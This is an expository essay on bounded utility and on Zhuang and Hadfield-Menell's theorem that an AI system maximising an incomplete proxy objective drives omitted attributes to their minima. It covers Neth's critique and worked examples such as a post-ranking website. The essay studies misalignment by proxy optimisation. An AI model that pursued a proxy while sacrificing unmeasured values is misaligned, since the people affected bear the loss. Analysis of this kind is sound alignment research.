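# Bounded utility functions and finite worst-case loss from incomplete objectives

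## Utility, bounds and incomplete objectives

A utility function gives each state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The function is bounded if all its numbers lie between two limits. Whether human utility is bounded is an old question in decision theory, the study of rational choice, where it arose from gambles with enormous prizes. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, because a machine that maximises a partial description of what people care about can ruin the things the description leaves out, and the possible damage depends on how low utility can go.

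Partial descriptions of a goal cause trouble even when no machine is involved. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a university department that measures its research success by counting publications and then tries to maximise the count. At first the research benefits. But the staff have limited time, so to keep raising the count they stop caring whether a paper is significant or original and publish many variations of the same one, which makes the research worse.

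An attribute is an aspect of the world, measurable at least in principle, on which the value of the outcome depends. In the department's case, the attributes are the number of papers, their significance and their originality. True utility is the function that ranks states of the world, and gambles over them, by what the people concerned care about. For the department, that is research success, which depends on all three attributes. An incomplete proxy is an objective that depends on only some of the attributes in true utility. The publication count is an incomplete proxy, and significance and originality are its unmentioned attributes. (Neth writes "features" for attributes and "subset proxy" for an incomplete proxy.) If true utility is a function of n attributes, the proxy is a function of k of them, with k smaller than n.

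Neth takes this model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which opens with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgot about food, and starved. The paper's modern example is a system that ranks posts for the users of a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because users have finite attention and the page has finite space, the model limits the sum of the squares of the attributes to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

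Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the proxy is the unweighted sum of revenue and engagement quality. The ranking that maximizes true utility has 5 of each attribute, for a true utility of 20. The ranking that maximizes the proxy has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other attributes, for a true utility of about 14.1.

A proxy that omits nothing can still fail, for instance by giving the right attributes the wrong weights. The model also assumes that there is a correct way to trade attributes off against each other. Neth acknowledges that when the attributes are the well-being of different people, this assumes an answer to the hard problem of comparing one person's utility with another's.

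### Gambles and the utility scale

A person can choose between certain outcomes using only a ranking of them, but most choices have uncertain results, and for those a ranking is not enough. A gamble, also called a lottery or prospect, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a lottery with three prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. The average payment is 50 + 90 + 40 = $180. For a person who has no other money and whose utility is the natural logarithm of dollars, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The three prizes have utilities of about 4.61, 5.70 and 5.30, so the expected utility of the lottery is about 5.07, the same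 as the utility of having about $160. This person would sensibly choose a certain $170 over the lottery, even though the lottery pays $180 on average.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using a person's preferences between gambles to work out their utilities, and so whether their utility curve is a logarithm or some other shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To place Bangkok between the other two, we offer the person a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chances until they are indifferent between the gamble and Bangkok for sure. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 3/4 if we set Amsterdam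 at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok gets 4, and every preference between gambles stays the same. Preferences over gambles determine a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility except for the choice of zero and unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in where they put zero and in the size of a degree.

The method works only for someone whose preferences are orderly enough. Four axioms make that precise:

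- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is worse than B and B worse than C, some mix of A and C is worse than B and some other mix is better.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when the same chance of the same third gamble C dilutes both.

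A mix here is a gamble that gives A with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the person can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Continuity is the axiom that matters most for bounds. It implies that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people balk at this when the bad outcome is their own death and the gain is $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite a very small risk of being killed by a car.

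The textbook form of the theorem covers a finite set of outcomes, so utility is bounded by its values at the best and worst outcomes. Bounds become a real question when there are infinitely many outcomes, as when lives can always be longer, populations larger or disasters worse.

### Ceilings and floors

A utility function u has a ceiling if there is a number M such that u(s) ≤ M for every state s. It has a floor if there is a number m such that u(s) ≥ m for every state s. "Bounded", without qualification, means both. The function need not ever reach its ceiling or floor, only stay on the right side of it. Five simple functions of a single attribute x cover the cases:

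| Function | Range of x | Floor | Ceiling | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | all numbers | none | none | a straight line, rising forever to the right and falling forever to the left |
| log x | x > 0 | none | none | plunges without limit as x nears zero, and climbs ever more slowly to the right |
| 1 − e^(−x) | x ≥ 0 | 0 | 1 | starts at 0, rises steeply, then flattens out just under 1 |
| −e^(−x) | all numbers | none | 0 | almost flat just under 0 on the right, dropping ever faster on the left |
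| 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the sigmoid | all numbers | 0 | 1 | an S lying between two horizontal lines |

The logarithm has no upper bound, although it flattens so much that it seems to level off. It reaches a utility of 100 only when x is about 2.7 × 10^43, and it is still rising there. Diminishing returns therefore don't guarantee that utility is bounded. Economists have mostly not insisted on a bound. *A Note on the Representation of Bounded Utility Functions* (2009) reports that most of those who proposed convenient formulas for an investor's utility of wealth chose either power functions or the negative exponential, the type in the third and fourth rows. It criticizes the power functions for having no bound over all positive wealth.

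Those two rows contain the same curve, with one shifted up by 1. The first has a lower bound only because x stops at zero. If x can be negative, there is no lower bound. At x = −10, the function −e^(−x) is already about −22,000.

A person can believe that utility has an upper bound without believing that it has a lower bound, and vice versa. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) doubt that extra years of happy life have bounded value. They are even more sceptical of a lower bound, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become any less bad as they accumulate.

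How a person ranks guaranteed outcomes doesn't show whether their utility is bounded. Suppose one person has utility x and another has utility equal to the sigmoid of x. They rank every pair of states the same way, because the sigmoid always rises with x. But they choose differently between a guaranteed x = 4 and a coin toss between x = 0 and x = 10. The first person prefers the toss, since its expected utility is 5 and the guaranteed outcome has a utility of only 4. The second prefers the guaranteed outcome, which has a utility of about 0.98, compared with about 0.75 for the toss. Because boundedness affects only choices that involve risk, nearly all arguments about it concern gambles.

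### Infinite, unbounded and very large

An infinite utility, an unbounded utility function and a bounded utility function with a very large bound lead to different choices, though people often confuse them.

An outcome with infinite utility is better than any finite amount of anything else. Pascal's wager assumes that eternal life with God has infinite value, so any nonzero probability of it outweighs every worldly good. A von Neumann–Morgenstern scale cannot represent such an outcome because every utility on the scale is a finite number, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that infinite utility violates the continuity axiom.

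A utility function can be unbounded even if every outcome has finite utility. If utility equals x, and x can be arbitrarily large, each state has a finite value but there is always a better one. No one prize justifies a long shot at every probability, but for any given probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the long shot worth taking. A gamble can still have infinite expected utility when all its prizes are finite, as in the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinitely many possible prizes.

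If utility has a ceiling, some probabilities are so small that no prize can compensate for them, and how small depends on the height of the ceiling. Suppose one good year of life is worth 1 and the ceiling is a million billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of something close to the ceiling is then worth nearly a million good years, and the chance has to fall below one in a million billion before it is worth less than a single year. So although this person's utility is bounded, their choices look much like those of someone with no bound at any probability a human being is likely to think about. *Bounded Utilities and Ex Ante Pareto*, a study of how bounded utility fits with utilitarianism, also makes the point that bounds can keep tiny probabilities of huge outcomes from dominating a decision only if the upper bound isn't very high and the lower bound isn't very low.

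A utility bound can only be high relative to some difference in utility. Multiplying every utility by a million raises a ceiling of 1 to a million but changes no preferences. The meaningful measure is the distance to the ceiling or floor compared with an ordinary difference in utility, such as that made by a year of life.

### A floor on utility and a minimum on an attribute

The distinction between an attribute's minimum and a floor on utility is also especially important for incomplete objectives. Attributes usually have a lowest level they can physically reach. For example, a department can't publish fewer than zero papers, and a forest can't have fewer than zero trees. A floor on utility depends on what people care about, and it can exist with or without a minimum on the attribute, just as an attribute can have a minimum when utility has no floor.

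Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, which has no lower bound. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each attribute and a true utility of about 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, maximising it pushes beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. A world that started with 2 of each, and so a true utility of 4, ends up slightly better off. Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us", referring to the bound on beauty.

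Suppose instead that beauty could fall to −100, a world of extreme ugliness. Optimizing the same proxy would push beauty to that minimum, because each reduction allows slightly more happiness. Happiness would rise only to about 4.32, so true utility would be about −96. Only the minimum for beauty has changed, while the people's values and the objective are the same as before. Because x + y is unbounded below, an even lower minimum would produce a larger loss.

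If these people's true utility is the sigmoid of x + y, their loss is bounded. Even if beauty falls to minus a billion, utility stays above 0. With a logarithmic utility, the attribute is bounded instead. It can never drop below zero, but utility falls without limit as the attribute approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under a certain condition, optimising an incomplete proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss of utility, provided the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. No true utility function with a lower bound meets this condition, and Neth finds it implausible for that reason, since proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study only bounded value functions, and one of their models uses a scale from 0 for the worst imaginable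 outcome to 1 for the best. They still find objectives that are close to the true one by their test, but whose unlimited optimisation reduces expected human value to that of the worst possible state. On the 0 to 1 scale, the loss can never exceed 1, but that may be everything there is to lose.

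## The theorem that an incomplete objective can cost without limit

The idea that an incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage comes from a theorem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell presented at NeurIPS in 2020. In their introduction, they write that a machine that keeps optimising any fixed incomplete proxy will eventually leave people "arbitrarily worse off", whatever state the world starts in. Their theorem is weaker than this claim because it depends on how low the attributes can physically go.

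### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s_1, …, s_L), one for each attribute people care about. True utility U is a continuous function of all L numbers and strictly increasing in each, so more of any attribute is better if nothing else changes. Attributes people want less of, such as pollution, must have their signs reversed.

A cost function C represents the limit on resources. It is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute k also has a minimum value, b_k. In Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y, the cost function is 2^x + 2^y − 20 and both minima are zero.

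The designers pick J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L, and write a proxy that depends only on those J. The machine then changes the world along a continuous path that starts at the present state and passes only through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise assume only that the machine succeeds, meaning that proxy utility along the path approaches its supremum, the smallest number that no feasible state's proxy utility exceeds, or increases without bound if there is no such number.

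The theorem assumes nothing about the machine's method or the path it takes, so it covers any sufficiently good optimiser, but it describes only where optimisation leads in the long run. A machine could take a century to do any harm and still fit the model. The model also contains no uncertainty, and it assumes that only the machine changes the world.

### Where the unmentioned attributes end up

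Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it depends on. If the machine's path converges to a state s*, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in s*.

To prove this, suppose that some unmentioned attribute k is above its minimum b_k in s*, and lower it slightly without going below b_k. Because C is strictly increasing, the cost is now strictly below zero. Because C is continuous, the machine can then slightly increase some attribute j that the proxy includes, and the new state is still feasible. The new state has higher proxy utility than s*, because the proxy doesn't depend on k and the increase in j raises it. But by assumption the path takes proxy utility to its supremum, and a path that converges to s* can't do that if a feasible state has higher proxy utility than s*. So every unmentioned attribute must be at its minimum in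 s*.

In the best feasible state of the happiness and beauty example, each attribute is about 3.32 and uses 10 of the 20 units of resources. Lowering beauty by 1 frees 5 units, enough to raise happiness to about 3.91. If the proxy is happiness, this trade raises the proxy but lowers true utility from 6.64 to 6.23. The machine can keep making such trades until beauty reaches its minimum.

The proof doesn't depend on what people care about, so, as Neth notes, it also applies to a proxy that is merely correlated with true utility, as when people care only about x and the machine maximises y. For the same reason, Theorem 1 can't establish that optimisation does any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives an example in which it is the best possible state. Let the feasible states be those with x + y ≤ 5, let true utility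 be x + 2y, and let the proxy be y. Each unit of x that the machine gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. True utility therefore ends at 10 if x can fall to 0, and at 110 if x can fall to −100.

### Theorem 2 and the compactness condition

To prove harm, the paper needs a way to say that optimisation leads to a bad state, and it does this with a level of true utility, u. Optimisation is u-costly if true utility ends up at or below u on every path that maximises the proxy. More exactly, if proxy utility converges to its supremum, the limit of true utility must be at most u. Proxy utility might instead keep dipping and coming back towards its supremum, and then true utility only has to keep coming back down to u, or as close to u as we like. (Neth replaces the limit with a limit superior, which also covers paths on which true utility never settles.)

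u can be any number. If u is the true utility of the starting state, "u-costly" means that the machine does no better than leaving that state unchanged. If u is minus a billion, "u-costly" means a catastrophe.

Theorem 2 states that, for a given U and C, two conditions are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that the proxy leaves out, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly if b_k < B.

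A set of points in L-dimensional space is compact if it contains its boundary and fits inside some ball, however large. Since U and C are continuous, the sets in the theorem always contain their boundaries, so they are compact exactly when they fit inside a ball. This condition does not depend on the minima b_k.

Neither requirement alone bounds the set of states. Attributes can fall without limit while C(s) ≤ 0, since lowering them only reduces C, and they can rise without limit while U(s) ≥ u. Requiring the overlap of the two sets to be compact means that a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or has utility below u.

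The happiness and beauty example meets the condition. Neither quantity can exceed 4.32, because 2^4.32 is about 20. So if their sum has to be at least u, neither can be lower than u − 4.32, and the states in question all lie inside a square. The example with true utility x + 2y and the limit x + y ≤ 5 does not meet the condition. Lowering x by 2 and raising y by 1 leaves true utility unchanged and reduces x + y by 1, so we can repeat this forever without exceeding the limit. The condition also fails for any true utility function with a lower bound, which is one of Neth's objections to it.

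### Why compactness leads to loss

The more important half of the proof uses compactness to find the number B. It fixes a level u, a proxy, an unmentioned attribute k, and the minima of all the other attributes.

1. Take all the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, respect the minima of the other attributes, and have true utility of at least u. Call them the acceptable states, and ignore the minimum of k for now. If there are none, every state the machine can reach is worse than u, and the proof is finished.
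2. Otherwise, the acceptable states form a compact set. A continuous function always has a highest value on a compact set, so some acceptable state has the highest proxy utility of them all. Call this state a and its proxy utility m.
3. Start from a and make the trade from Theorem 1: lower k a little and spend the resources on an attribute in the proxy. The result has proxy utility above m. The machine can make this trade as long as the minimum of k is lower than the level of k in state a. That level is B.
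4. If b_k is below B, then, some feasible state has proxy utility above m, so the supremum is above m as well. A machine whose proxy utility converges to the supremum must at some point pass m for good. No acceptable state has proxy utility above m, so from then on every state on the path has true utility below u.

Step 2 of the proof needs compactness. In the x + 2y case, proxy utility can rise forever among acceptable states, so there is no highest value m for the machine to exceed.

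For the other half of the theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that compactness fails for some u, so some attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while true utility stays at u or above. They then construct a proxy that increases as the attribute moves in that direction, and a zigzag path on which proxy utility rises towards its supremum while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

### Ever lower minima

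For happiness and beauty we can calculate B. State a is the one with the most happiness among those where x + y is at least u, so it lies where x + y = u and 2^x + 2^y = 20. When the proxy is happiness, the thresholds are:

| Level of true utility, u | Optimisation is u-costly if beauty's minimum is below |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.26 |
| 0 | −4.32 |
| −100 | −104.32 |
| −1,000,000 | −1,000,004.32 |

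The theorem has the form "for each u there is a B", so the threshold B can depend on the level u. Swapping the two would give the much stronger, and false, claim that a single minimum is low enough to bring about every loss, however large. For example, if beauty can fall no lower than −100, true utility ends at about −96, far above −1,000,000.

The loss is finite in every world the model describes. True utility increases with each attribute, so no feasible state can be worse than the one with every attribute at its minimum, and that state has a finite utility. No proxy can do worse than take the world to that state. "Arbitrarily bad" is therefore a claim about a family of worlds with the same U and C but lower and lower minima. Neth also reads the theorem this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go beyond what they proved when they write that the machine's sequence of states will be "unboundedly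 undesirable in the limit".

The stronger claim would be true if some unmentioned attribute had no minimum, because that attribute would then lie below every threshold in the table, and true utility would fall without limit in a single world. But the paper assumes that each attribute has a lowest value, as most attributes do.

A moderate loss doesn't require an extreme minimum. The world that starts with a true utility of 4 gains slightly if beauty can't go below zero, but the table's second row implies that it ends up worse off if beauty can fall even to −0.3. A small difference in one minimum can thus determine whether a proxy is worse than doing nothing. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, lists low minima first among the conditions under which the machine does more harm than good, explaining that they allow the AI to cause damage.

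### When the condition holds

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a simpler test. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the rate at which true utility rises with it, divided by the rate at which cost rises with it. This is roughly the utility that one more unit of resources would buy if we spent it on that attribute. Their Proposition 1 is that compactness holds if three things are true:

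- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero.
- U and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of functions of one attribute at a time. The value of beauty, for example, can't depend on how much happiness there is.
- Raising any attribute by one unit always costs at least some fixed amount of resources, η, which is greater than zero.

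A utility function that is bounded above can pass this test. Suppose true utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), which never exceeds 0, and the feasible states are those with x + y ≤ 10. The best state is x = y = 5, with a utility of about −0.013. If the proxy is x and the minimum of y is 0, the machine ends at x = 10 and y = 0, with a utility of about −1. If the minimum of y is −10, the final utility is about −22,000, and if it is −20, about −485 million.

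A utility function with a floor cannot meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose that an attribute has a sensitivity of 2 at its present level, and that η is 0.5. The sensitivity never increases as the attribute rises, so it stays at or above 2 as the attribute falls. Each unit of the attribute that the machine gives up frees at least 0.5 units of resources, and each unit of resources was providing at least 2 units of utility. Every unit given up therefore lowers utility by at least 1 unit, however far the attribute has already fallen, so giving up a million units lowers utility by at least a million.

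The machine puts the resources into other attributes, which adds some true utility. But the sensitivity of those attributes tends to zero as they rise, so past some point each unit of resources adds less utility than it would have preserved in its original use. From then on, true utility falls at least linearly, so it eventually drops below any level u.

These conditions are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. Happiness and beauty do not meet the last one, because the cost 2^y flattens out as y becomes more negative and further cuts to beauty free almost nothing, but the theorem still applies to them. It does not apply to the functions on a 0 to 1 scale that Cross and colleagues study, for which they needed different proofs.

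### The recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with the website where a machine ranks posts. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The best ranking has a true utility of 20. Optimizing the proxy, which counts revenue and engagement quality, yields a true utility of about 14.1, a loss of about 5.9.

The loss or gain against the status quo depends on where the website starts. In the paper, it starts with a chronological or random ranking that has high diversity and well-being. Suppose these are 7 each and revenue and engagement quality are 1 each, for a true utility of 16. As the machine shifts resources towards the proxy, true utility first climbs, reaching as much as 20 when all four attributes are equal. It then falls, passes 16 again when revenue and engagement quality reach 7, and ends at 14.1. The paper's graph of proxy and true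 utility has this shape. The four attributes are interchangeable in the formulas, so a proxy made of any two leads to the same final utility, but the route can differ. If the designers had chosen diversity and well-being, which already start at 7, true utility would have fallen from 16 straight away. A website that started with 3 of each attribute, for a true utility of 12, would gain, because it would also end at 14.1.

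So the loss here is finite and fairly small. Lower minima wouldn't make it larger, because the example doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, although the paper's caption to the graph implies that it does. The feasible states form a ball of radius 10, so the compactness condition holds. But the cost function has to be strictly increasing in every attribute, and a sum of squares is not. Below zero, the square grows as the attribute falls, so a well-being of −5 adds as much to the cost function as a well-being of 5.

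If the attributes can't be negative, this makes no difference, and Theorem 1 correctly predicts that diversity and well-being end at zero. Theorem 2, however, is about what happens as the minima drop. Suppose well-being could fall to −1,000. The machine would still leave it at zero, since a negative value would waste resources that could go to revenue. No ranking can have a true utility below −20, which occurs when each attribute is −5.

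The theorem applies to the example after a small change. Each attribute now uses resources equal to its square when it is positive and to its own value when it is negative, so a well-being of −50 frees 50 units of resources. The best ranking still has a true utility of 20, and with minima of zero the proxy still leads to 14.1. With minima of −50 for diversity and well-being, the proxy leads to 10 each of revenue and engagement quality and a true utility of −80. With minima of −1,000, true utility ends at about −1,935. Whether anything on a website could be that bad depends on websites and what people value, and can't be settled mathematically.

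### What the reviewers questioned, and the proposed remedies

The four NeurIPS reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper raised no objection to its proofs but doubted their significance. One complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" without much discussion, so a hasty reader might think the results deeper than they are. In this reviewer's paraphrase, Theorem 2 is nearly a tautology: going arbitrarily far must reduce utility arbitrarily, unless there is a way to go arbitrarily far without doing so. That is about right as a description of compactness, but it omits that the proof also establishes that a machine maximising the proxy has a reason to bring about terrible states, which could exist without anyone having such a reason.

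The same reviewer wanted the paper to use only linear utility functions and convex sets of feasible states, with pictures. The published version keeps the general functions, though its recommendation example has a linear utility and a convex feasible set. Another reviewer thought it obvious that a user can lose a lot when the objective covers only some attributes, and saw no justification for assuming that utility is continuous and always increasing. One reviewer objected to the whole premise because engineers build AI systems for limited tasks and test their objectives before using them. That objection was more natural in 2020 than it is now that companies sell general-purpose agents. That reviewer also doubted that a single number can represent human preferences over broad and general tasks, a doubt that applies to every argument that starts from a true utility function. The meta-review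 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper acknowledged the worries about realism but recommended the paper for turning "accepted lore" into mathematics that others could discuss and build on.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose ways to avoid the loss. If the machine holds every unmentioned attribute at its present level, the designers can use a proxy that rises exactly when true utility does. Alternatively, people can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. This produces steady improvement if each new proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the machine never lowers an attribute needlessly, and it doesn't change the world too much between updates. Combining the two approaches leads to the best feasible state.

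All of this requires a great deal of knowledge. One reviewer pointed out that nobody can calculate sensitivities without knowing the true utility function, and anyone who knew it could simply give it to the machine. Neth adds that designers use proxies because some attributes are hard to measure, and a machine can hardly keep an attribute constant if nobody can measure it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, still consider it unclear whether scenarios like the one in this model are easy to avoid. Holding attributes fixed can also be a bad idea even when it is possible. The reviewer gives the example of a growing tree whose height the proxy leaves out. The machine would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

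## What changes when true utility has a floor

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Neth asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. He accepts Theorem 1, but he thinks the compactness condition in Theorem 2 is the wrong explanation of the harm. The condition excludes every true utility function that has a floor, and even where it holds, the minimum values of the attributes may not be low enough to cause much damage.

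### Why a floor breaks compactness

Compactness requires that, for every number u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u fit inside some ball. Neth's proof needs only one value of u. Suppose U has a floor m, and let u = m. Every state satisfies U(s) ≥ m, so the second condition excludes nothing, leaving all states with C(s) ≤ 0. No ball can contain that set, because lowering an attribute only reduces the cost.

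Neth counts this against the condition, and he thinks gambles give independent reasons to reject unbounded utility functions. To show that a proxy can fail even when utility has a floor, he changes the happiness and beauty example, in which 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither attribute can fall below zero. He replaces the true utility x + y with the sigmoid of x + y. The best state and the machine's final state stay the same, with true utilities of 0.9987 and 0.9859, so the machine still misses the best state although compactness fails.

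The loss in this example is tiny because beauty cannot fall below zero. To see how a floor affects large losses, we need an example in which the unmentioned attribute can fall a long way.

### The same ruin on two scales

Let the two attributes be s1 and s2, with s1 + s2 ≤ 0, so that once resources run out, a unit more of one costs a unit of the other. The proxy is s1, and the minimum of s2 is −b. The machine pushes s2 down to −b and s1 up to b. Suppose that true utility is

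U = −e^(−s1) − e^(−s2).

As in the earlier example with this function, U has a ceiling of 0 and no floor. The best feasible state is s1 = s2 = 0, where U is −2.

We can define a second function, V = U/(1 − U), which equals −1 + 1/(1 − U). Since U is always negative, 1/(1 − U) lies between 0 and 1, so V lies between −1 and 0. V rises whenever U rises, so the two functions rank all states identically, but V has a floor at −1.

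| State | U | V | Share of the largest possible loss in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| best feasible state | −2 | −0.667 | 0% |
| proxy maximised, b = 1 | −3.09 | −0.755 | 27% |
| proxy maximised, b = 5 | −148 | −0.993 | 98% |
| proxy maximised, b = 10 | −22,026 | −0.99995 | 99.99% |

When b goes from 5 to 10, the loss against the optimum grows about 150-fold on the U scale but by less than 0.007 on the V scale. The loss in V barely grows because it can never exceed one third, the distance from the optimum at −0.667 to the floor at −1, and a machine with a modest amount of room already loses nearly that much.

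### What remains of Theorem 2

Theorem 2 applies to U but, as Neth proves, not to V. Much of the theorem still holds for V, because the world, the machine and the ranking of states are the same in both cases. A short derivation shows this, but it goes beyond what Neth or Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove.

The half of the proof that goes from compactness to loss fixes a level u and uses compactness only at that level. The argument therefore works at every level where the set of states is compact, even if the sets at other levels are not.

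Let m be the floor of U, the largest number that U never falls below. Suppose the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u above m. Then for every such u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute k the proxy omits, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly if b_k, the minimum of k, is below B. Since u can be as close to m as we like, true utility approaches m as b_k falls, and the loss against the optimum approaches the difference between the utility of the best feasible state and m.

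We can calculate the thresholds for V:

| V ends at or below | Equivalent level of U | Holds if the minimum of s2 is below |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −9 | −2.18 |
| −0.99 | −99 | −4.60 |
| −0.999 | −999 | −6.91 |
| −0.9999 | −9,999 | −9.21 |
| −1 | none | no minimum is low enough |

V never reaches its floor of −1, since any state can be made slightly worse by lowering an attribute. The floor therefore removes only Theorem 2's prediction that utility will fall to −1 or below, which is impossible for V.

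Neth's sigmoid example also satisfies the weaker condition. To reach any given utility level between 0 and 1, x + y must be at least some fixed number, and the states with C(s) ≤ 0 that meet this requirement all lie inside a square, whether or not they respect the minima. If beauty could fall to −100, true utility would end at about 3 × 10^−42.

The result can be stated without utility numbers. Let t be any state, however bad, and suppose the feasible states at least as good as t form a compact set. If the minimum of some attribute missing from the objective is low enough, the machine produces a state no better than t. This depends only on how people rank states, so it holds for both U and V.

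But a floor on true utility does not guarantee that the machine drives utility close to it. With the same constraint and proxy, let true utility be W, the sigmoid of s1 plus the sigmoid of s2, which has a floor of 0. When the machine finishes, s1 is b and s2 is −b, so W is 1 whatever the value of b. No feasible state has a higher W, so the machine does no harm. The weaker condition fails because the feasible states with W ≥ 1 form an infinite straight line.

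In W, each attribute's contribution has its own floor, so losing s2 entirely lowers W by a limited amount, which gains in s1 can offset. V equals −1 + 1/(1 + e^(−s1) + e^(−s2)), so if either attribute is low enough, V is close to −1, its floor, however high the other attribute is. Someone who would accept complete loneliness in return for enough money has values more like W. V is the better model if no sum would be enough and life without any friendship would be close to the worst life possible.

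### Why a ceiling doesn't help

U never exceeds 0 and Theorem 2 fully applies to it, so an argument that utility is bounded above does not affect the theorem. The best-known arguments for bounds start from gambles with enormous prizes, and they could undermine the theorem only if similar reasoning applies to enormous penalties.

A ceiling can even make the theorem easier to apply. In the x + 2y example, compactness fails because gains in y can always compensate for losses of x. In U, each attribute contributes at most 0, so gains in one can offset only limited losses in the other. If U is at least −9, neither e^(−s1) nor e^(−s2) can exceed 9, so neither attribute can be below about −2.2. Since their sum can't exceed 0, neither can be above about 2.2.

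### Why a floor means nothing without gambles

A utility function is ordinal if it records only how someone ranks the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that comparing averages of ordinal utilities makes no sense, because changing the numbers while keeping the ranking can reverse which average is higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model contains no gambles, so no choice a person could make in it would reveal whether their utility is U or V. The loss to the same people, with the same preferences in the same world, can therefore be described as unlimited or as never more than a third, depending on which function is used.

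Someone who maximises expected U and someone who maximises expected V would accept different gambles. Suppose each must choose between the modest damage of b = 1 for certain and a gamble that leads to the b = 10 disaster with probability p and otherwise to the best state. The U-maximiser gambles only if p is below about 1 in 20,000, while the V-maximiser gambles if p is below about 27%. If the disaster is b = 20 instead, the U-maximiser's limit drops to about 1 in 450 million. The V-maximiser's limit stays at about 27%, and even worse disasters would barely lower it.

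In behavioural terms, a person's utility has a floor if there is some fixed risk of disaster they would accept to avoid a moderate loss, however bad the disaster is. The figure of 27% is so high because V's floor is close to its everyday losses. A lower floor would give a smaller figure, but never zero.

As long as each gamble has finitely many outcomes, both people satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the axioms can't show which of them has the better attitude to disaster. Neth makes a related point that an AI system that obeys the axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function, but the axioms don't restrict which one, so the system could still kill everyone.

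### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that don't depend on whether utility has a floor. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, a machine whose path converges ends with all the unmentioned attributes at their minima, so under Minimal Balance it can't end in a best state. The happiness and beauty example satisfies the condition, because beauty is 3.32 in the best state.

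He supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were people dividing a fixed stock of resources, the proxy would represent the best deal for only some of them. A good deal for the whole group would presumably not leave the others with nothing.

Minimal Balance is a plausible assumption, but it doesn't always hold. In one of Neth's own examples, the constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and neither attribute can be negative. A given level of happiness x uses eight times as many resources as the same level of beauty y and counts half as much. The best feasible state has no happiness and about 3.58 of beauty, and a machine that maximises beauty alone reaches that state. Compactness holds in this example and Minimal Balance fails. In the sigmoid example, Minimal Balance holds and Compactness fails, so neither condition implies the other.

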